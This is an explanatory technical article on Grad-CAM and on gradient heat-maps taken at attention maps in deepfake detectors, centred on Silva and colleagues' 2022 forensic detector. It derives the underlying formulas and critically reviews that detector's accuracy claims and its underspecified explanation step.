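# Explaining a detector with gradients taken at its attention maps

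## Detectors, attention maps and the standard gradient heat-map

A detector is a model that scores whether something is present in an input, such as a forged face in a photograph or a pedestrian in a street scene. A heat-map is a picture with the same shape as the input that marks how much each region supposedly mattered to the score. People who have to act on the detector's output want these pictures. A moderator who receives only "forged, 0.97" has nothing to check, but a bright patch along the jawline at least gives them somewhere to look. The usual method, Grad-CAM, takes gradients at the last convolutional layer of a network. The alternative, used with one deepfake detector in 2022, takes them at the detector's attention maps, which are grids of weights that set how much each region counts.

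### What a detector computes

The raw output of a detector is a logit, an unbounded number that rises with the evidence for a class. A forgery detector gives one score per image or clip, and an object detector gives one per box. A final function converts logits into probabilities. For a single logit $y$ this is the sigmoid, $p = 1/(1+e^{-y})$; for several classes it is the softmax, which exponentiates each logit and divides by the total. Korchi and Waga (2026), in *Deep Learning for Deepfake Image Detection*, trained networks that end in one sigmoid output. Shahid and Mehboob (2026), in *Does Federated Training Degrade Explainability?*, used a network with two logits, one for "real" and one for "fake". If a single output $y$ is the logit for "fake", the logit for "real" is $-y$, so any change that raises one lowers the other by the same amount.

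Explanations normally start from a class's logit rather than its probability. With several classes, the probability also rises when another class's logit falls, so its gradient mixes evidence for the class being explained with evidence against the others.

A convolutional network computes feature maps between the pixels and the logit. It slides small learned filters over its input, and each filter produces one map, a grid with one number per image region. The number is high where the filter's pattern occurs. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, describe such a grid as a map of where a visual pattern is present. Later layers filter these grids again, and the patterns become more abstract as the grids become coarser. The detector of Shahid and Mehboob takes in a face crop of 224 by 224 pixels, and its last feature maps measure 7 by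 7. Each cell therefore corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels, although its value depends on a wider area.

The gradient measures how the logit $y$ responds to small changes in these numbers. $A_k(i,j)$ denotes the value of feature map $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$. The derivative $\partial y/\partial A_k(i,j)$ is the rate at which the logit would change if that value changed slightly and every other value in the layer stayed fixed. If the derivative is 0.5, raising the value by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.005. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes the derivatives for all cells of all maps in a single backward pass, so gradient heat-maps take little compute.

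The weakness of gradients is that they only describe the effect of slight changes. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, a review of 57 method papers, stress that gradients measure local sensitivity and not necessarily causal contribution. If a pattern is so strongly present that a little more of it no longer moves the logit, the gradient there is close to zero, yet removing the pattern altogether might lower the score.

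### From class activation mapping to Grad-CAM

The earliest heat-map of this family, class activation mapping (CAM), needed no gradient. Zhou and colleagues worked with networks that do very little after the last convolutional layer: they average each feature map into one number (global average pooling) and take a weighted sum of those averages. With $w_k$ for the class's weight on map $k$ and $Z$ for the number of positions in the grid,

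$$y = \sum_k w_k \, \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A_k(i,j) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\Big(\sum_k w_k A_k(i,j)\Big).$$

Swapping the two sums leaves a bracket on the right with one value per position, so it can be drawn as a heat-map, and its average is the logit. (There is normally also a constant term, which Zhou and colleagues set to zero.) The heat-map therefore shows exactly how the cells of the last layer add up to the score, but not how the pixels contribute to it. Each class has its own weights and so its own map. For one photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlighted the rounded upper part and the map for "palace" highlighted the flat lower part.

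The price was the architecture. Anyone whose network ended in several fully connected layers had to strip them out and train again. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, put the cost for VGG-16, a standard image classifier, at a rise in classification error from 30.38% to 33.40%. Their own method (the name is short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping) leaves the network alone and obtains the weights from gradients instead:

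$$a_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A_k(i,j)}, \qquad \text{heat-map} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k a_k A_k\Big).$$

The method runs the image through the network, keeps the feature maps of the chosen layer, and backpropagates from a chosen logit to that layer. It averages the gradient over each map to get one weight per map. It then sums the weighted maps, sets negative values to zero (ReLU), and enlarges the small grid to the size of the image.

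In an invented example, a 2-by-2 grid has two feature maps, one that responds to blending seams and one that responds to natural skin texture. Their weights for the "fake" logit are 0.5 and −0.25. If the seam map's values across the four cells are 0, 3, 0, 1 and the skin map's are 2, 2, 0, 1, the weighted sum is −0.5, 1, 0, 0.25 and the heat-map is 0, 1, 0, 0.25. The second cell has the highest value because its strong seam response outweighs its skin-texture response. The first cell's negative value was evidence against forgery, but the heat-map doesn't show it because the ReLU sets negative values to zero.

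Applying the formula to one of the networks that Zhou and colleagues used reproduces the old method. The derivative of $y$ with respect to $A_k(i,j)$ is $w_k/Z$ at every position, so $a_k$ equals $w_k$ up to a constant that disappears when the heat-map is rescaled. More generally, if a network's first step after its last feature maps is to average them, the gradient is uniform across each map and averaging it loses no information. In earlier layers, the gradient usually varies with position. Pooled-gradient weighting averages out that variation, but elementwise weighting keeps it by multiplying map and gradient position by position.

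Selvaraju and colleagues used the ReLU to keep only the features with a positive influence on the class, since negative values probably belong to other things in the image. Without it, the error of their heat-maps at locating objects rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. They also flipped the sign of the gradient to map the values the ReLU normally discards, which mark regions whose removal would make the network more confident in the class. For a forgery detector with a single output, this flipped map is the heat-map for "real".

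### Why the last convolutional layer

Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer because they expected it to offer the best compromise between meaning and spatial detail. Deep layers respond to high-level patterns such as parts of objects, while shallow ones respond to edges and textures, so deep feature maps separate the classes better. The fully connected layers that follow lose the spatial layout, so the last convolutional layer is the deepest one that still has a spatial grid for the heat-map.

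Their evidence for the choice is weaker than its later popularity suggests. They drew the heat-map for "tiger cat" at successive layers of VGG-16 and AlexNet, an older classifier, and judged by eye that it got worse in shallower layers. In a 200-layer residual network, the map changed little between most neighbouring layers, but changed more where the network reduced the dimensions of its feature maps. These comparisons concern only whether the map highlights the cat.

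A forgery need not have distinct parts the way a cat does. In *On the Detection of Digital Face Manipulation*, Dang, Liu and colleagues (2019) observed that a camera leaves a "fingerprint" in the high-frequency content of a real image, which editing software disturbs. They therefore added their localising module in the middle of the network, between the fourth and fifth of eight middle blocks, where each cell corresponds to a patch of suitable size. If the traces of a forgery are fine-grained and local, the best compromise for a forgery detector could well lie at an earlier layer than it does for a cat classifier.

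The formula can be tried on a detector's attention maps because it requires only a differentiable score and a set of grids that the score depends on. Selvaraju and colleagues wrote that the technique can visualise any activation in a deep network.

Even so, practice has mostly not changed. In October 2026, Shahid and Mehboob computed Grad-CAM at the final convolution of EfficientNet-B4, a pretrained network they had tuned to detect face forgeries. In the same month, Korchi and Waga used the last convolutional feature map of their own small network and the final spatial features of MobileNetV2, a larger pretrained one. *Benchmarking Spatial, Spectral, and Self-Supervised Cues for Face Forgery Detection* (Cunha, Sotomaior and colleagues, September 2026) compared six families of detector. It applied Grad-CAM to the three convolutional families and to DINOv3, a pretrained transformer. For the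 two transformers trained from scratch, it used attention rollout, which doesn't need gradients. Three papers are a small sample, but they are consistent with Shahid and Mehboob's remark that Grad-CAM is still the most widely used explanation technique for convolutional networks.

Korchi and Waga also drew heat-maps of their two networks for the same face. The pretrained network's map spread over the upper face, while the small network's concentrated near the eyes. Both maps could be correct, because each explains a different network.

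### Faithfulness and localisation

Papers judge heat-maps by their faithfulness and localisation, but do not always distinguish the two. A heat-map is faithful if it highlights the regions that the detector's score depends on. Measuring this requires changing the detector or its input and observing the effect on the score. Localisation is how well the heat-map overlaps a region that somebody marked independently of the detector, such as the box around an object or the mask of pixels that a forger altered. Measuring it requires an annotated image, but need not involve the detector's score.

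Selvaraju and colleagues tested Grad-CAM for both localisation and faithfulness. For localisation, they kept only the cells above 15% of the heat-map's maximum, drew a box around the largest connected region and compared it with the annotated object. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the top prediction had the wrong class or box for 56.51% of the images. For faithfulness, they covered patches of 2,510 images, recorded how much the score changed for each patch, and correlated the changes with the heat-map. Grad-CAM's rank correlation was 0.254, which is higher than the 0.208 for class activation mapping and the 0.168 for guided backpropagation, a method that traces gradients back to the pixels, but far below the 1 of a perfect match.

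A classifier from the same paper shows how the two standards can disagree. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on 250 web images of each. It did well on validation images from the same search engine but reached only 82% accuracy on the test images. The heat-maps were bright on faces and hairstyles. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women, and the network had learned to sort people by sex. An annotator asked to mark the evidence for "doctor" would outline the white coat and the stethoscope, so these heat-maps would score poorly on localisation. But they appear to describe the network correctly, because accuracy rose to 90% after the team added male nurses and female doctors to the training set, keeping its size the same.

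A forgery detector can go wrong in the same way if, for example, the forged half of its training set went through a different compressor from the real half. A heat-map that highlights the swapped face would then be misleading about what the detector relies on.

Some overlap scores do not measure localisation. Shahid and Mehboob's "Explanation IoU", for example, measures the overlap between the heat-maps of two differently trained detectors, and both heat-maps can highlight the same wrong region.

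### Three things called an attention map

The literature uses "attention map" for three different things. One is the heat-map that an explanation method produces. Selvaraju and colleagues use the term this way when they compare how well "different attention maps" point to objects. "Heat-map" is the safer word for this, because the detector doesn't compute it to reach its score. The other two are working parts of the detector.

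In a convolutional network an attention map is a learned spatial mask. The face-manipulation detector of Dang and colleagues is a clear example. From the feature maps $F$ at some layer, a small extra module computes a single grid $M$, and the network continues with

$$F' = F \odot \mathrm{sigmoid}(M),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies position by position. The sigmoid keeps every weight between 0 and 1, and the same grid multiplies all the feature maps. A region with a weight near 0 practically drops out of everything that follows. In one version a convolution produces $M$ directly. In another, $M$ is an average mask plus a mixture of ten templates, which Dang and colleagues extracted from 100 real manipulation masks.

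In a transformer, the attention map is a matrix of weights. The model cuts the image into patches and represents each patch by a vector called a token. In self-attention, every token takes a weighted mix of all the tokens, and the entry in row $r$, column $s$ of the matrix is the share of token $s$ in token $r$'s mix. Each attention head produces its own matrix. The small vision transformer that Cunha and colleagues trained has three layers with four heads each, so it produces twelve matrices per image, with a row and a column for each of the 196 patches.

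It is tempting to skip the gradients and display these weights as they are. After all, they determine how much each region counts. What they leave out is the class for which it counted. Put a mask $m(i,j)$ in front of the averaging and weighted sum of the earlier formula, an arrangement that goes by the name of attention pooling, and the logit becomes

$$y = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} m(i,j)\sum_k w_k A_k(i,j).$$

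The mask scales each region's contribution, but the inner sum determines its sign. A region with a mask weight of 0.9 may be the best evidence that a face is forged or that it is genuine. The "real" and "fake" logits use the same mask and differ only in the $w_k$.

An experiment by Dang and colleagues supports this. They trained one version of their detector using only the labels "real" and "fake", with no guidance for the mask. Its area under the curve (the chance that a random forged image scores higher than a random real one) was 99.76%. But when they used the mask to classify each pixel as real or forged, it was correct for only 12.89% of pixels. That is far worse than guessing, and reversing every classification would have given 87.11%. Most likely, nothing in the training determined whether high or low mask values should mean "forged", and the later layers worked equally well with the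 opposite convention.

Training can fix the convention. When Dang and colleagues added a loss that pulled the mask towards the true manipulated region, pixel accuracy rose to 88.44%, and the average of the mask alone then detected forgeries with an area under the curve of 99.69%. Such a mask does carry class information, because it learned from the true masks. But it predicts where the forgery lies and doesn't measure how much the final logit depended on each region.

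Attention matrices have the same gap and a second one. Their weights are never negative, so they cannot distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. Transformers also contain residual connections, which carry each token past the attention step unchanged and add it back afterwards. Eshghi and colleagues list these connections among the reasons why "attention alone is not explanation", because some of the information that reaches the logit bypasses the attention weights.

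## A deepfake detector explained through its attention maps

Silva, Bethany and colleagues (2022) built the detector described in *Deepfake forensics analysis* for forensic examiners, who can't inspect every suspicious upload by hand and can hardly defend an unexplained score in court. Neural networks score the video, a heat-map marks the part of the face that supposedly drove the score, and the examiner then runs frequency tests on that part. The forgeries in the training data date from 2020 or earlier, so the detector's accuracy is now only of historical interest. Its explanation step is still relevant because it takes gradients at the attention maps.

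### From video frames to attention maps

The system keeps 10% of a clip's frames. RetinaFace, an existing face detector, finds the face in each frame, crops it and aligns it by its landmarks to produce a 320 by 320 pixel image. During training, random flips, noise, blur, sharpening and colour changes make these images more varied.

Three networks then score each face. The first is Xception, a convolutional classifier that many deepfake detectors use. The second is Xception with an added attention layer, and the third is EfficientNet-B3, another convolutional classifier, also with an added attention layer. The system averages their three probabilities, then averages over the frames to score the clip.

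The two networks with attention first compute feature maps in the ordinary way. Silva and colleagues call these $F$ and the attention maps $A$, whereas $A$ stands for the feature maps in the Grad-CAM formula. The added layer computes $A = f(F)$, where $f$ consists of convolutions, a step that standardises their outputs, and a non-linear function. It produces $M$ grids with the same height and width as the feature maps. The designers choose $M$, and training determines what each grid responds to.

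*See Better Before Looking Closer* (Hu, Qi and colleagues, 2019) introduced this design to tell apart bird species, dog breeds, car models and aircraft types. Such classes share an overall shape and differ in small details. Silva and colleagues adopted the design because the same is true of real and forged faces. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, $f$ is a 1-by-1 convolution, so each cell of an attention map depends only on the feature values in the same cell. Each attention map is therefore a learned mixture of the feature maps it later multiplies.

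That multiplication is attention pooling. The network multiplies every feature map by every attention map, position by position, and averages each product over the $Z$ positions of the grid:

$$P_{kn} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A_k(i,j)\,F_n(i,j).$$

With $N$ feature maps this gives a table of $M \times N$ numbers, which is the final classifier's only input. The invented seam map from the Grad-CAM example has the values 0, 3, 0, 1 across four cells, which an ordinary network would average to 1. If one attention map is 1 in the two upper cells (the forehead) and 0 below, and another is the reverse (the mouth), pooling gives 0.75 for "seam at the forehead" and 0.25 for "seam at the mouth". The classifier can then weight the two differently, which it couldn't do with a single mask followed by averaging.

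The formula doesn't restrict the attention values to between 0 and 1 or make them add up to 1. Hu and colleagues rescale a map, by subtracting its minimum and dividing by its range, only when using it to select an image region for the training step described below. The pooling uses the raw values, so 0.8 in one attention map doesn't necessarily mean the same as 0.8 in another.

Working code may include steps that the published formula omits. A Chinese-language blog post, *WSDAN 论文及代码解读*, goes through PyTorch code for the design. After the averaging, this code takes a signed square root, rescales the whole table to length 1 and multiplies it by 100. The blogger remarks that the WSDAN paper doesn't mention the square root. Silva and colleagues mention only the averaging, and a personal blog is poor evidence about their detector. Still, these steps would change how the logit responds to an attention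 map, so anyone reproducing the heat-maps would need to know whether the detector included them.

### Tying each map to a facial part

Nobody tells the network which attention map should cover the mouth. Silva and colleagues rely on a center loss, an extra training penalty that Hu and colleagues adapted from face recognition. If $p_k$ is the row of the pooled table that belongs to attention map $k$, and $c_k$ is a running average of that row over the training images, the penalty is

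$$L_A = \sum_{k=1}^{M} \lVert p_k - c_k \rVert^2, \qquad c_k \leftarrow c_k + \beta\,(p_k - c_k),$$

where $\beta$ sets how fast the average moves. A map that picked out the mouth in one image and an ear in the next would produce very different rows and pay for it. The cheapest solution is to pick out something similar in every image.

But the penalty compares features, not positions, so it doesn't guarantee that a map will focus on a named part of the face. Silva and colleagues report that the maps tend to lie around the forehead, mouth and nose, but they give no count.

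The system also uses the attention maps to alter the training images. In attention cropping, it marks the cells of one map that exceed a threshold, draws the smallest box around them, enlarges that part of the face to full size and feeds it back to the network with the same label. In attention dropping, it blanks out the marked region instead, and the network has to reach the same answer from the rest of the face. Hu and colleagues set both thresholds at 0.5 on the rescaled map.

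Their tests on images of 200 bird species measured how much each component contributed. The plain network classified 83.7% of the test images correctly, and attention maps with pooling raised this to 86.4%. Adding attention cropping gave 87.8%, adding attention dropping gave 87.4%, and adding both gave 88.4%. Random cropping and random dropping gave 86.8% and 86.7%, so most of the benefit of cropping and dropping came from choosing the region well. The complete system's accuracy rose from 86.6% with four maps to 89.4% with 32, then levelled off.

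Hu and colleagues also tested where the maps lie. They averaged all the attention maps of an image, without using gradients, and drew a box around the bright area. The box and the bird overlapped by less than half in 18.3% of images, compared with 40.8% for an ordinary Inception network, the kind they had built on. Silva and colleagues did not run a test like this on faces.

When the method is applied to faces instead of birds, blanking out part of an image can make its label wrong. A sparrow with its head blanked out is still a sparrow, so the label is still correct. But if a forger has altered only the mouth, blanking out the mouth leaves a genuine face labelled "fake". The training data of Silva and colleagues mostly avoid this problem because whole faces were pasted in. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) describes using a mask that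 reached up over the forehead and blending only a narrow band along its edge. A detector for smaller edits would have to deal with the problem.

### How well it detected forgeries

The DFDC collection contains 128,154 clips, 104,500 of them forged using eight families of methods. Silva and colleagues trained their networks on it and tested them on 5,000 ten-second clips with added noise and distracting overlays. They then ran the trained networks on two collections not used in training. Celeb-DF contains face swaps all made with one method. WildDeepfake consists of videos from the internet, with no control over how they were made or compressed. The table gives the accuracy, with the area under the curve in brackets.

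| Network | DFDC | Celeb-DF | WildDeepfake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 83.88% (0.911) | 89.37% (0.967) | 68.08% (0.780) |
| Xception + attention | 91.44% (0.972) | 92.74% (0.978) | 71.33% (0.782) |
| EfficientNet-B3 + attention | 80.23% (0.916) | 79.20% (0.881) | 54.55% (0.753) |
| All three combined | 92.20% (0.975) | 93.64% (0.984) | 72.73% (0.808) |

The DFDC accuracy is 92.4% in the abstract but 92.20% in the detailed results. It is also hard to compare with other entries, because the 5,000 clips match neither of the official test sets Dolhansky and colleagues describe, which have 4,000 and 10,000 videos. The clips are probably a subset.

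A more serious discrepancy concerns unseen data. Silva and colleagues write that the model "maintains the same accuracy" on data it wasn't trained on, and the abstract repeats the claim. This is true for Celeb-DF, but on WildDeepfake, which is closer to what an examiner receives, the error rate rises from 7.8% to 27.3%. About half the items in WildDeepfake are forged, so guessing would give an error rate of about 50%. Silva and colleagues also cite an area under the curve above 0.8 as evidence of robustness, but the combined system just reaches that figure and none of its members does.

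The advantage of attention also shrinks on WildDeepfake. Adding the attention layer and its training scheme to Xception raised accuracy by 7.6 points on DFDC but by only 3.3 on WildDeepfake, where the area under the curve barely changed. EfficientNet-B3 with attention did even worse. If "positive" means "fake" in the published breakdown, as is usual, it classified 92% of the WildDeepfake items as fake, including most of the real ones. Two of the breakdown's rows for WildDeepfake don't add up to 100%, so it should be read with some caution. Heat maps for such a network would often mark supposed evidence of forgery on a genuine face.

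*kaggle dfdc*, by Zhao, Cui and Zhou, documents the code for an earlier system with the same three members, with which their team came second in the DFDC contest. The system crops faces with RetinaFace and combines a plain Xception with two versions of the design of Hu and colleagues, one built on Xception and the other on EfficientNet-B3. It also did worse on one test set than on the other, with a log loss (an error score where lower is better and always answering 50% would give 0.69) of 0.29 on the public set and 0.43 on the private one. The detector of Silva and colleagues therefore had a precedent, and their work differs from the contest entry in its explanation and forensic analysis.

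### The explanation step and its ambiguities

Silva and colleagues call their explanation Grad-CAM "with a focus on features and attention maps". It broadly follows the usual Grad-CAM procedure, but propagates the gradients back to the attention layer. The published description does not fully specify several steps, and the main text is inconsistent with the caption of the figure that illustrates them.

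One difference between the text and the caption is how they describe the weighting. In the text, the method multiplies every pixel of every map by its own gradient and then averages across the maps, which is elementwise weighting. In the caption, the gradient values determine how important each attention map is, and the heat-map is the weighted sum of the maps, which seems to be the pooled-gradient weighting of the original Grad-CAM.

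The text and the caption also differ on which maps enter the sum. The text describes weighting the feature maps, although it names both feature maps and attention maps as places to send the gradient. The caption mentions only attention maps. Elsewhere in the paper, Silva and colleagues promise a "combined analysis of feature and attention heat maps", which suggests two heat maps side by side, but they don't explain how an examiner should combine them.

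The text and the caption also describe gradients of different quantities. The text uses the prediction, while the caption uses the decision's loss, the number that training tries to reduce. Computing a loss requires a correct label, which nobody has for a questioned video, so one would have to assume a label, presumably the class that the network predicted. Another figure fits the text better than the caption, because it shows one heat-map for the "fake" prediction and one for the "real" prediction, both taken at the attention layer.

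One of the ensemble's three networks, plain Xception, has no attention layer, so attention maps cannot explain its third of the vote. The other two networks have separate attention maps, and Silva and colleagues give no rule for merging them or choosing between them. A heat-map from Xception with attention explains that network's score, which may differ from the combined score the examiner sees.

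Silva and colleagues state that each averaged value lies between −1 and 1. Products of gradients and map values have no such limits, so they presumably applied some rescaling that they don't describe. They also present the method as pixel attribution, meaning that it measures how small changes to individual pixels would affect the prediction. But the gradient stops at the attention layer, so it measures the effect of changes to cells in a coarse grid rather than to pixels.

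This means that two competent programmers could follow the paper and produce different heat-maps from the same network and the same face, though it doesn't make the paper's heat-maps wrong.

### From heat-map to frequency analysis

The software crops the regions of the face where the heat-map exceeds a threshold and analyses them for statistical traces that a camera would not leave. A human examiner then weighs the results together with the heat-map and the score.

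One analysis is the two-dimensional Fourier transform, which splits the crop into wave patterns of different fineness and direction. The convolutions in face-generating networks can leave unusual amounts of energy at particular frequencies. Silva and colleagues show the transforms of a real and a forged sample and point to abnormal frequencies in the forged one.

The other uses the discrete cosine transform, the same operation that underlies JPEG compression. The software cuts the crop into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and turns each block into 64 coefficients. One coefficient gives the block's overall brightness, and the other 63 give the strength of progressively finer patterns. Across many blocks, each of the 63 roughly follows a Laplace distribution centred on zero,

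$$p(x) = \frac{1}{2\beta}\,e^{-|x|/\beta},$$

a sharp peak whose width is set by $\beta$ (unrelated to the $\beta$ of the center loss). A small $\beta$ means that the pattern is nearly absent from most blocks. Silva and colleagues plot the average $\beta$ at each frequency for real and for forged images. The curves are very similar at the low frequencies, so any usable trace has to come from the finer patterns.

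Both analyses could help an examiner, but the evidence for them is limited. A difference between averages over many images can't be used to work out how often a single crop would be classified correctly. Silva and colleagues don't report that rate, and they don't report any trial with examiners.

The frequency findings do not confirm the heat-map either. In the DFDC forgeries, a generator produced the whole inner face, so a crop from almost anywhere inside it should contain the generator's traces, whether or not the heat-map is well placed. Testing whether the heat-map adds anything would require comparing its crops with randomly placed crops of the same size.

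Silva and colleagues expect human review to help most where the networks are unsure. In 60% of the errors they examined, the predicted probability was within 0.5 of that of the true class, whereas most correct predictions had a probability near 1. The networks were more confident in the other 40% of errors, which made up about 3% of clips in the DFDC test. An examiner who opened the heat-map only for doubtful scores would miss many of these errors.

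### No measurements, and no clear successor

Silva and colleagues showed their heat-maps on a few example faces but didn't evaluate them quantitatively. They didn't remove the highlighted regions to see whether the score fell, or compare the heat-maps with the true area of manipulation. Tsigos, Apostolidis and colleagues (2024) make the same observation in *Towards Quantitative Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods for Deepfake Detection*, and find that four other papers on explainable deepfake detection also rely on a few samples. The figures from Silva and colleagues therefore show that the method produces plausible heat-maps, but not whether the heat-maps are faithful or whether gradients at the attention maps do better than ordinary Grad-CAM on the same networks.

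Attention layers were already widespread in this field. *Deep Learning Technology for Face Forgery Detection* (2024), a survey, lists many detectors that use them. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, two of whom had been on the contest team, describe one in *Multi-Attentional Deepfake Detection* (2021). It has several spatial attention maps and a training penalty meant to keep them on different regions. The explanation method seems not to have spread in the same way. A limited search found no later forgery detector that takes gradients at learned spatial attention maps, though one may exist.

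Other detectors come close to this approach. *Band-Attention Modulation Network for Robust Face Forgery Detection* (2024) shows its spatial attention maps unmodified and runs Grad-CAM separately. *Deepfake Detection with Spatio-Temporal Consistency and Attention* (2025) also uses attention maps without gradients, and acknowledges that people can hardly tell the maps of real faces from those of fakes. To make the effect visible, the researchers manually added exaggerated defects to real frames, and the maps then marked those defects. This is evidence that the attention layer responds to gross damage, but examiners have to assess subtle forgeries.

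The forensic half of the idea has a closer parallel in *A Hybrid Deep Learning and Forensic Approach for Robust Deepfake Detection* (2025), which pairs a Grad-CAM heat-map with a map of forensic residuals, such as breaks between JPEG blocks, so that an analyst can compare the two. For 82% of the correctly detected fakes, at least one map "overlapped meaningfully" with the manipulated region. Counting an overlap from either map makes this easier to achieve, and a centred blob might also do well, since the manipulated region is usually the middle of a face crop. The most recent papers are more careful about their pictures. Cunha and colleagues call theirs illustrative and not a quantitative evaluation, and Korchi and Waga warn against treating a heat-map as a verified marker of manipulation.

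*Learning to Discover Forgery Cues for Face Forgery Detection* (2024) argues against relying on attention maps at all, because they omit the weaker traces of a forgery and, when constrained during training, tend to spread over large areas to keep the classification accurate. The objection also applies to the heat-maps of Silva and colleagues, at least in the version that sums attention maps. Where every attention map is zero, the weighted sum is zero whatever the gradients are. But such a region also contributes nothing to the detector's score. A dark patch over a real but faint forgery trace could therefore accurately show that the detector ignored the trace, even though the heat-map failed to locate it.

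## What the gradient at an attention map measures

Silva and colleagues did not fully specify their heat-map formula, but the gradient it starts from can be derived exactly if the pooled table is the direct input to a linear classifier. The derivation also gives the conditions under which a heat-map built from that gradient accounts for the detector's entire score.

### The derivative

As before, $F_n(i,j)$ is the value of feature map $n$ at one cell of the grid, $A_k(i,j)$ is the value of attention map $k$ there, and $Z$ is the number of cells. Attention pooling produces the table $P_{kn}$, the average of $A_k F_n$ over all cells. A linear classifier gives each entry a weight $w_{kn}$ for the class in question and adds a constant $b$:

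$$y = b + \sum_{k,n} w_{kn}P_{kn} = b + \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\sum_{k,n} w_{kn}\,A_k(i,j)\,F_n(i,j).$$

The value $A_k(i,j)$ occurs only in the terms for its own map and its own cell. Differentiating with the feature maps held fixed leaves

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial A_k(i,j)} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_n w_{kn}\,F_n(i,j).$$

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the features at one cell, where each weight is how much that feature counts towards the class through attention map $k$. The sum measures the evidence for the class at that cell through that map. Apart from the factor $1/Z$, it has the same form as a class activation map, so a detector with several attention maps has several class activation maps, each with its own weights. For example, a blending seam might count heavily towards "fake" through the mouth map but hardly at all through the forehead map.

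The gradient adds class information that raw attention weights lack, because it is positive where more attention would raise the logit and negative where more attention would lower it.

### What counted and what would have counted

In this kind of detector, no feature reaches the classifier without an attention value multiplying it first. Multiplying each attention value by its gradient and adding over the maps gives one number per cell:

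$$h(i,j) = \sum_k A_k(i,j)\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial A_k(i,j)} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{k,n} w_{kn}\,A_k(i,j)\,F_n(i,j).$$

Summed over all cells, these numbers equal $y-b$ exactly. The constant $b$ is the score for a pooled table full of zeros, so it can't be attributed to any part of the face. The rest of the logit comes from the cells, and $h$ gives each cell's contribution.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, prove the corresponding result for ordinary feature maps when a single fully connected layer follows the last convolution. They compare the model to a regression $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, where the coefficients $w_1$ and $w_2$ describe the model in general and the products $w_1x_1$ and $w_2x_2$ explain one prediction. Attention pooling differs from this regression because the coefficient on an attention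 value consists of feature values, which change from face to face, so the gradient alone already describes the particular face.

The gradient and the product can look very different. If the detector ignored a faint seam at the hairline because every attention map is zero there, the product is zero, but the gradient is positive because the seam would have counted if the detector had attended to it. An examiner worried about attention maps missing weak traces would therefore want to see the gradient as well. However, the mouth map's gradient at the hairline deserves little trust if that map was nearly always zero there during training, because training would then have done little to fit the classifier's weights for hairline features that arrive through that map.

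With the feature maps fixed, the logit is linear in the attention maps, so the gradient accurately describes large changes to the attention values as well as slight ones. Setting one attention value to zero lowers the logit by exactly the product for that value, and zeroing a whole region lowers it by the region's total. If the product or total is negative, the logit rises. Changes to the face itself also alter the feature maps, so the gradient is reliable only for slight changes there.

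When a detector has separate logits for "real" and "fake", the softmax probability depends only on the difference between them. A region that raises both equally therefore doesn't affect the probability, yet it appears in both heat-maps. Since both logits use the same attention maps and feature maps, subtracting one $h$ from the other before applying the ReLU removes such regions. Before the ReLU, the result sums to the difference between the logits, apart from the constants.

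### Attention layer or feature layer

The same calculation at the feature maps, with the attention maps held fixed, gives

$$\left.\frac{\partial y}{\partial F_n(i,j)}\right|_{A\ \text{fixed}} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w_{kn}\,A_k(i,j).$$

Multiplying this by $F_n(i,j)$ and adding over the feature maps gives the same double sum, $h(i,j)$, as before. So with elementwise weighting and a fixed $A$, the attention layer and the feature layer give identical heat-maps. Any difference in practice comes from averaging or from the attention's dependence on the features.

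Averaging combines evidence from places that the attention maps separate. Pooled-gradient weighting gives attention map $k$ the weight $\frac{1}{Z}\sum_n w_{kn}\bar F_n$, where $\bar F_n$ is the average of feature map $n$ over the face. This weight includes evidence from cells where map $k$ is zero, but the heat-map is still dark wherever all the attention maps are zero. At the feature layer, the weights are $\frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w_{kn}\bar A_k$, and the heat-map can be bright in a cell that no attention map covers.

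In both cases the cells add up to $\sum_{k,n} w_{kn}\bar A_k\bar F_n$, whereas the true total is $\sum_{k,n} w_{kn}\overline{A_kF_n}$. For each pair of maps, the difference between the average of the products and the product of the averages is a covariance, which measures how far the attention map and the feature map are high in the same places. Attention pooling adds this information to plain averaging, and pooled-gradient weighting omits it at both layers. Draelos and Carin object to averaging for a related reason, which is that the gradient may indicate rescaling or changing the sign of single cells, and one weight per map can't do that.

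The other difference arises because the network computes the attention maps from the feature maps, $A = f(F)$. Ordinary backpropagation to the feature maps includes this second path:

$$\frac{dy}{dF_n(i,j)} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w_{kn}A_k(i,j) + \sum_k\sum_{i',j'} \frac{\partial y}{\partial A_k(i',j')}\,\frac{\partial A_k(i',j')}{\partial F_n(i,j)}.$$

The first term credits a feature for its value as evidence, and the second credits it for its effect on attention. A feature that responds to nostrils may reveal nothing about forgery but still get credit from the second term because it activates the map that covers the mouth and nose.

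How much the second path changes the heat-map depends on $f$. In the experiments of Hu and colleagues, $f$ is a 1-by-1 convolution. If a ReLU follows it and there is no constant term, each attention value grows in proportion to the features in its cell. The second path then adds exactly $h(i,j)$, so the elementwise map at the feature layer is $2h$, which looks the same as $h$ after rescaling. With a constant term, the two maps no longer match, and larger filters move credit between neighbouring cells. If $f$ ends in a sigmoid, the second path adds little in cells where the attention is close to 1, because the sigmoid is nearly flat there. Silva and colleagues standardise the outputs of their convolutions, which normally introduces constant terms, and don't name the non-linear function. Their two layers could therefore give different heat-maps even without averaging.

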